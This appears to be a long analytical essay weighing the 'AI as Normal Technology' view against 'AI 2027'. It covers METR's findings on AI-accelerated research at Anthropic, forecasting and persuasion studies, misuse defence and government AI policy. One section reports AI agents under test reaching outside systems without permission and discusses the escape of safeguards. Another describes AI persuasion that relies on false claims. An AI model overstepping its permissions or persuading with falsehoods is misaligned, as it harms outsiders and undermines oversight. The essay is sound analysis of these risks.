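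A doubling of pace also fits what both sides expect from the loop. If people contribute one unit of progress every round, a loop with an *r* of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace and leaves it there. A loop with an *r* of 1.1 more than doubles the pace after one round and then keeps accelerating it. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in methods, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This counts only slightly against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that research would get stuck, because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in its conclusion.

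The factor of two is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding also depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up with Mythos.

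Outsiders can't check most of this. The nonprofit METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to verify. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

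In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report, finding that its staff survey was little evidence of safety and that the company had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. METR was less critical in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

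The gradualists' best evidence concerns the part of research that AI has not taken over. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed these case studies in an August essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents failed in the outer layers of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich, which involve deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is any good. Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic had stronger models in training by then. The study is good evidence that people were still needed in mid-2026. It is also compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant that can't write an acceptable paper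 alone may still double the pace of someone who can.

### Steep curves and sudden jumps

Each side sometimes writes as if the other believed in a single moment when everything changes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual increase in automation, not a "discontinuous moment" of self-improvement, and they argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. The AI Futures Project replies that its models contain no discontinuities either. It compares its forecast to Mount Everest, which "you still wouldn't want to ski down" even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

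The real disagreement is about how fast capability would rise. A capability that doubles every four months never jumps, but after two years it is 64 times as large. To a ministry that revises its rules every three years, that would look much like a jump. Even a steep rise in capability could have small effects for a while if nobody outside the laboratory had reorganised to use it.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that illustrate the difference. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

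Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the loss values. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. At about 0.76, a later model began to answer open problems in mathematics that researchers had worked on for years, an ability nobody had forecast at that level. Pachocki's colleagues watched the solutions arrive one after another in a Slack thread. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the right token rose only modestly, from 40% to 47%.

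Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks AI could set off an "avalanche" of advances in this first stage of training as soon as 2027. AI's work in mathematics is a reason to take him seriously, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof needs no experiment and other mathematicians can check it. A new training method may need an expensive trial run. The economy also looked much the same the week after the Slack thread, so a sudden gain in capability does not necessarily have sudden effects.

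Pachocki's figures are weaker evidence for the loop than METR's. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, but he attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. METR's guess for Anthropic was about 80%. The gap may reflect differences between the companies or between the measures. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges: developers use different data, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and the measure ignores improvements made after the first stage of training.

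The last of these is a serious weakness. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, models learned to reason through long problems and became far more useful. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the recent curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tests on a small sample of text.

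### How the predictions in AI 2027 have fared

METR's finding allows the first check of the central forecast in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI makes research on training methods 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and four times as fast by March 2027. METR's factor of two isn't directly comparable with these numbers, because it covers all improvement in the models, including gains from more computing power.

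The figures can be roughly converted by assuming that better methods and more computing power each supplied half of the earlier progress, and that only the methods have sped up. For overall progress to double, the methods must then be improving three times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, AI alone would make them improve 2.6 times as fast as before. A smooth line between the scenario's two figures reaches about that level in October 2026. thezvi judges Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. But METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 converts to 1.5 to 4.2, so Anthropic could be at almost any point in the scenario from early 2026 to just past March 2027.

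Even this rough result is some evidence for the scenario, because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

Other predictions have a more mixed record. In the scenario, the American military signs contracts with AI companies in late 2026, but the AI Futures Project noted that the Defense Department had already signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them by mid-2025. Judging by payroll data through June, the turmoil among junior programmers has been milder than the scenario describes for late 2026. The most important forecasts are for later dates. The scenario's superhuman coder is due in March 2027, and the pace of research rises most steeply in the six months after that. METR's measurements don't directly show whether a laboratory can achieve that acceleration,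 because a self-improvement loop that is about to level off could look the same at this stage.

### What both camps agreed on

The two teams listed 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025.

1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology. People whose tasks it takes over can usually move to others. Automating part of AI research shifts the bottleneck elsewhere, so research speeds up, but not dramatically.
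2. Strong AGI that companies built and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology.
3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and a single system might do it.
4. AI may still fail at mundane tasks in 2029 and be too unreliable where failure is unacceptable. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before then.
5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.
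6. Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. Today's AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
8. Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers need protection.
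9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the AI industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, would be dangerous, and governments should look out for it.

Strong AGI, as the teams define it, would take over one task and also be better than the displaced workers at whatever task they turned to next, so new bottlenecks would no longer protect their jobs or slow down research. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore concede that their view would not hold if such an AI existed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it would very quickly become more important than any previous technology, and that it will more likely than not arrive within a decade.

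A year later, some of the shared forecasts look too cautious. The teams wrote that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work alone for long periods, and that in early 2029 it would still not independently discover new science. METR's horizon of at least 16 hours casts doubt on the first claim. OpenAI's mathematical results cast doubt on the second, although people chose the problems, so the results may not count as independent discovery. The forecast that research would not accelerate dramatically is more doubtful. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold that its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, a large acceleration came before strong AGI, and neither team can safely treat the period before strong AGI as normal.

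Both teams agreed that information about the latest capabilities should reach the public quickly, and that need has also become more pressing. Anthropic gave METR access, though no law required it, and METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages. The public can read the report's conclusions, but the company removed the analysis of what might slow the self-improvement loop, which is the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor's critics and defenders most need.

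## Human control, misuse and the choice between resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep growing indefinitely, but they don't think people will lose control of it as a result. They base this view on a distinction between intelligence and power.

### Intelligence and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can now change the planet's climate because they have far better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people owe their power to technology, and that AI is one more technology people can use. They therefore compare AI with a person who uses AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent. Chess is an exception, because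 a human partner can hardly improve on the computer's moves, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation.

On this view, a catastrophe requires two steps: growing capability gives AI systems a great deal of power, and those systems then act against people's interests. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, hoping to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in alignment and want to keep AI from gaining that power. For example, a pension fund could let an AI study every market in the world but give it no means of placing trades, so that however good its advice, someone at the fund would have to act on it.

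But if the AI could talk the fund's manager into any trade, or break into the trading system, it would in effect have the power to trade, whatever permissions the fund withheld. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the persuasion risk when they write that control is much easier if superhuman persuasion "turns out to be an unfounded concern". Much of their case for human control therefore depends on their prediction about persuasion, which they discuss in only a few paragraphs.

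### Control as a kind of work

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize discussions of control for concentrating on two extremes: leaving safety decisions to a well-trained AI, or having a person approve everything it does. They expect the second to fail, because the person will soon approve actions without checking them or a less careful competitor will win. They suggest borrowing methods from older kinds of engineering. Suppose a city uses an AI to refund parking fines. The city could give the AI access only to the refund account, make every refund reversible for a week, have a simpler program halt payments above a daily limit, and have an auditor check a sample each month. People would still be in control without approving each refund.

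Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work, much as factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and check quality. They quote Karen Levy, who points out that if computers took over motorway driving, truck drivers would still secure the load, keep food cold, make repairs, and deal with customers and paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying tasks, which is harder than it sounds, for example when outsourcing a software project.

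Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will bring about most of this shift. Control work grew, as they predicted, at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where more people reviewed code as AI wrote more of it. But reviewers checked a smaller share of the code changes, which weakened human control of each one. The company had no obvious commercial reason to check more, since it didn't have to reverse changes any more often.

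Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how market forces failed in social media, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble social media and others to resemble transport. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see whose product was at fault, and the company suffers for it. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, so the companies had less reason to be careful, and regulators were slow to act. The comparison suggests that regulators should worry most about uses of AI whose failures are hard to trace to a product.

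### The prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expected this to hold particularly for teams of humans, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They argued that chance makes some error unavoidable in both areas, and that skilled people already perform close to the limit.

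On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in the contest, which the forecasting website Metaculus runs each season. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants had forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars.

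This result contradicts the belief that AI can't compete with good human forecasters, but not the prediction, because people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best and the contest didn't set AI against a trained team. The contest also covered only four months, whereas many institutions need forecasts several years ahead.

Metaculus ran a closer test over the summer, with a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had trailed by 20 points, which means that they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower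 than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring round (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*), but only four did in the summer.

The reported significance test implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could already be somewhat better or still somewhat worse. Other evidence also suggests a tie. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. De Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete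 with the best human forecasters, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close. He has an interest in the result because he works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament scores support him.

The prediction has therefore held so far, though it now looks less secure. If people are near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then level off, and its scores to date fit that pattern. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next few tournaments, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Even a lasting tie would let more people afford a good forecast. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

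### The prediction about persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested persuasion much more thoroughly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

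The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' slight improvement was not statistically significant, and they still lost. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual who was more persuasive than the AI.

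AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write short replies at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader gave them false information.

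In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

These results don't contradict the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. A person loses nothing by changing her mind about a policy, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly acting against her own interests. In their essay, they dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. They published that objection more than a year before these results, so they didn't invent it to save the prediction.

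The results contradict two of the reasons behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought skilled people were already near the limit of persuasion, but AI went well beyond them, at least in text. They also thought speed mattered in few areas of life, but here it seems to have made most of the difference. Slow typing isn't a minor failing for a political campaign that wants to hold a million conversations, though a defender could treat it as one that the prediction might allow for, like impatience.

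The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any lasting effect on donations. A single conversation therefore gives an AI little lasting influence, but nobody yet knows what repeated conversations would do. The fading matters less for fraud, because the victim only has to stay persuaded until the money is gone. An AI that only matched a skilled con artist would be consistent with the prediction but would still do great harm, because it could talk to far more victims at once.

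### When agents under test went too far

In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without permission. The two camps' existing arguments lead to different readings of this.

Narayanan and Kapoor would treat dangerous behaviour by an AI agent as a failure of ordinary security. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that an AI has to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be shut down immediately and redesigned. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can find and fix, partly with the help of other AI. On this reading, testing has worked if it exposes dangerous behaviour before a product goes on sale, and the remedy is to give agents fewer permissions and stronger barriers.

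Kokotajlo's team would see it as an early example of AI escaping the safeguards people rely on. If developers can't contain today's agents during a planned test, the team has reason to doubt that developers could contain a superhuman one.

The incidents don't show whether the agents had aims of their own, since an agent can overstep its limits just by being careless about how it completes a task. They do weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and not from development, because these agents affected outsiders before any customer had used them. They also weaken the claim that agents pursuing a badly specified objective will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous", because an agent that can get into someone else's system is not ineffective.

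Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison supports more research, but it is a poor argument for waiting, because astronomers had seven years to look again and the asteroid wasn't changing, whereas AI is becoming more capable.

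### Why misuse needs a separate argument

Even if AI changes the economy slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, that won't protect people from criminals, because a gang that wants to extort money from a hospital can use a new AI the day it comes out.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that training AI models to refuse harmful requests will always be a weak defence, because the model often lacks the context to identify what a request is for. An attacker who wants an employee's password might ask for a summary of her public posts and then, separately, for a friendly email about her hobby. Each request is harmless on its own, and only the attacker knows how they fit together. A model strict enough to refuse them would be useless to marketing departments. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives, with email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff who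 know what to look for.

Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic because defenders can use AI too. In their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, they point to fuzzers, programs that search software for weaknesses by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better at this than unaided people, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they knew their own systems best and could fix whatever they found. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rougher, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

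Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, that organisations adopt new technology slowly, complicates defence against misuse because most defenders are organisations. A hospital that needs years to use AI well in its wards may be just as slow to use it for defence. Large software companies can move faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. Even if AI favours defenders in principle, it could still favour attackers for several years in the places that are least prepared.

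Biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get, for instance by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI, but they would help less if AI became good at teaching the practical skill or finding ways around the screening.

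### Thompson's objection and the reply

Derek Thompson considers AI normal for the economy but abnormal for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan say he can understand both a government that treats AI as normal and lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, and one that treats AI as abnormal and bans products it considers too dangerous. He leans towards the second approach but is rather vague about the restrictions he wants.

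Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an AI policy measure is by three features: whether it is precautionary, whether it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses normal government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. An emergency order that took a model off sale because criminals might use it would have all three. A law that required a licence for every new model would have only the first two, because a legislature would have passed it. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary safety tests before a model's release low on this scale, and they call export controls on chips a modest step.

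Kapoor and Narayanan also draw on past attempts to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. These are good examples of governments overreacting, but they don't show how often that happens. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a case that points the other way: terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept more surveillance by the FBI.

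The three marks are useful, but they don't separate restriction from resilience as cleanly as the reply implies. A rule that DNA companies must screen their orders is precautionary, and it spares AI companies only by shifting the burden to DNA companies and customers who have done nothing wrong. That may well be the right choice about who should bear the burden, since screening burdens society less than banning a general-purpose tool would.

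Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the biggest weakness in their plan. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to pass laws, find money and share warnings, and they say the American federal government isn't known for being good at this. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with a signature. Kapoor and Narayanan want to repair normal policymaking because doing so would also help with every later technology. Thompson could reply that a defence that depends on repairing the government first won't be ready in time.

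### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The reply's main practical objection to restriction is that it can't last, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium and its core techniques are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in May 2026 that the public has access to capabilities "at most a few months" behind the best, through open-weight models and paid access to the leading companies' systems. They gave no measurement to support this estimate.

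The estimate combines paid access to a company's models with access to open-weight models. A company can watch its customers and cut off one who seems to be planning an attack, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A government considering restrictions most needs to know the lag for open-weight models alone, which may be longer than the combined estimate.

A few months can also be a large gap when progress is fast. If time horizons double about every three months, as METR found, a model three months behind the best can handle tasks only half as long. Defenders could use each new capability before most attackers had it, though each lead would be temporary. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that well-designed tests before release could give defenders more time.

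How much that time helps depends on how fast defenders can use it. A hospital that needs nine months to replace its weakest systems can do a third of the work in a three-month head start, but the head start doesn't help if the hospital hasn't begun. The estimate therefore supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that resilience is urgent, but it doesn't show that restriction is useless, because a short delay helps more when defenders are using it to prepare.

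"AI as Normal Technology" claims that AI has no physical bottleneck, but it also lists scarce computing power among the things that slow the invention of new methods. The most advanced models need a great deal of computing power, so scarcity may limit who can reach a capability first. It may not stop others from reaching it later, once the methods are known and the cost has fallen. The nuclear comparison is therefore a weak argument for trying to stop the spread of today's models, and a somewhat stronger one for trying to slow the development of new ones.

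### The proposal to delay superintelligence

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, Kokotajlo's team proposed an international deal on a verified slowdown in AI development to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal goes well beyond any law or accord that governments have adopted.

The plan is extraordinary by some of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks but not by others. It is plainly precautionary, but it need not bypass normal government, since a legislature could debate and ratify a treaty. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A slowdown meant to stop criminals from misusing chatbots penalizes developers for what the criminals do. But if the danger is that the AI itself escapes control, the company that builds it is directly responsible, and Kapoor and Narayanan's second mark does not apply. Their reply is about misuse, so it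 leaves much of the case for delay unanswered.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a better objection, that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $61,000 in 2040, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of small data centres instead of a few enormous ones. If open-weight developers are only months behind the leaders and can keep up their pace, the deal would also have to bind them almost as soon as the leaders stopped.

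The AI Futures Project's proposal doesn't need the limits to last forever, though. A delay would succeed if researchers solved alignment before the limits failed, or if societies used the time to prepare. The proposal and the case for resilience are therefore less opposed than they seem, because slow institutions need time above all. But one side could cheat by developing AI in secret, which both camps have warned against, and a failed deal could leave the least scrupulous developer in the lead.

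### Which mistake would be worse

The table compares the two approaches in each kind of world. "Restriction" here means licences, limits on release or a slowdown, and "resilience" includes making powerful models widely available to defenders, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

| | AI proves normal | AI proves abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| **Restriction** | A few companies control the best models. Defenders lose useful tools, benefits arrive late, and governments keep powers they didn't need. | Governments have fewer developers to watch, and researchers have more time to solve alignment. If the limits fail, society is badly prepared. |
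| **Resilience** | Attacks still happen, but defences limit the damage and no single failure is decisive. | Many people hold systems that nobody can control, and defences built against human attackers may not work. |

Narayanan and Kapoor most fear the top-left outcome, needless restriction. They think it would concentrate power in companies and governments and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws, just as computer worms once exploited the widespread use of Windows. They add that restriction could help create the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, developers who rely on a model to judge whether each request is safe have a reason to give it more private data and more independence. Kokotajlo's team most fears the bottom-right outcome, because a society that loses control of superintelligence may have no chance to correct the mistake.

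An official might try to choose between them by arithmetic. If needless restriction would cost *C* and unprepared superintelligence would cost *D*, and the other two outcomes cost nothing by comparison, restriction is the better choice when the probability that AI is abnormal exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *D*).

If a disaster would be nine times as bad as a needless restriction, restricting AI is the better choice when the probability of disaster is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Someone who counts human extinction as an almost unlimited loss would restrict AI at almost any probability of extinction above zero.

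Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but AI catastrophe has no past record to count from and no reliable model. Forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude, and the costs are just as uncertain. They also object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. These are strong reasons to distrust any particular estimate, but the official must still choose a policy, and a decision to encourage open-weight models also relies on an uncertain judgment that the risk is low.

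Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view proves right. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and stronger defences against known threats pass that test. The wide release of powerful models doesn't, because, as they concede, it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously, and say that policymakers should be ready to change course. That would be difficult with open-weight models, because a legislature can't withdraw a model that people have already copied. A licensing law is easier to reverse because it can be repealed, though governments are often slow to give up powers.

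The safest course for now is to begin with measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete US federal action on any of these three.

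## How governments have described and treated AI since 2023

In 2023 governments warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2025 most of them talked about growth, and by late 2026 the American government was calling all AI "super intelligence". Their requirements for AI companies changed much less. Few officials answer all four questions in the same document. They usually describe what AI can do or how dangerous it is, and say little about how fast it will change society.

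### Warnings of catastrophe in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because the models did not do what people intended. This view of the danger is close to that of Kokotajlo's team. But the signatories promised only to study the risks and keep meeting, and each country remained free to choose its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor would have had few objections to this approach.

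President Joe Biden had signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* two days before the summit opened. It described AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The perils it listed first were fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition, most of which are among the dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most pressing. The order also required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests, but did not make them seek permission. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

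At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release any model they couldn't keep below it. No government had legally required anything so strict. But each company would set its own limit and judge whether it had crossed it, so the promise depended on the company's willingness to give up a product. The governments in Seoul treated safety, innovation and inclusion as equal goals, but within a year safety had become a lower priority than the other two.

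### Opportunity and adoption in 2025

France called the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He compared AI to the steam engine, said it would make workers more productive without replacing them, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, while China and about 60 others signed. Vance's view of work resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, but they think slow change gives governments time to make policy, whereas he argued for making less of it.

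A few days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would set aside bias and free speech and focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Its researchers kept testing advanced models, so Britain was still worried about AI, but about a narrower list of dangers. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and it also kept testing models.

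The US AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed on 23 July. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summarised it as a call to remove "onerous regulations". *Winning the Race* predicted an industrial revolution and an information revolution at once. Yet it also said that the main bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, which is almost exactly Narayanan and Kapoor's point about diffusion. Its more than 90 proposals included support for open-weight models, government testing for national security risks and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Trump kept up the language of competition in November, when he launched a programme to use AI in science and described a "race for global technology dominance" (text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*).

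China's government centred its AI policy on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The government wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it expects a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Jeffrey Ding recommends this focus on adoption to countries that want to gain power through technology.

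These targets aren't a forecast that AI will change China in a decade. Like most measures of adoption, "penetration" can overstate use, since a ministry could count a phone with an AI assistant even if its owner never used it. The plan is still a useful test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive. If China met its 2030 target and large gains in productivity followed, a determined government would have shortened that delay. If output hardly changed, they could cite the result as evidence that people can have access to AI without using it.

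### The American order on early access

India hosted the fourth large summit in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. The first, held a little over two years earlier, had been about safety. At the Indian summit, only one of the seven working groups was on safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as jobs, science and wider access to computing power.

The federal government then became concerned about AI safety again because of Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributes a draft executive order to fears that such systems could threaten national security and the economy. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release.

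*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House cancelled the 21 May signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said he didn't want to endanger the lead over China, and *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he also mentioned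 jobs.

Trump signed the executive order anyway twelve days later. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change shortened the government's preview of AI models from 90 days to 30 (GigaLaw, *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*).

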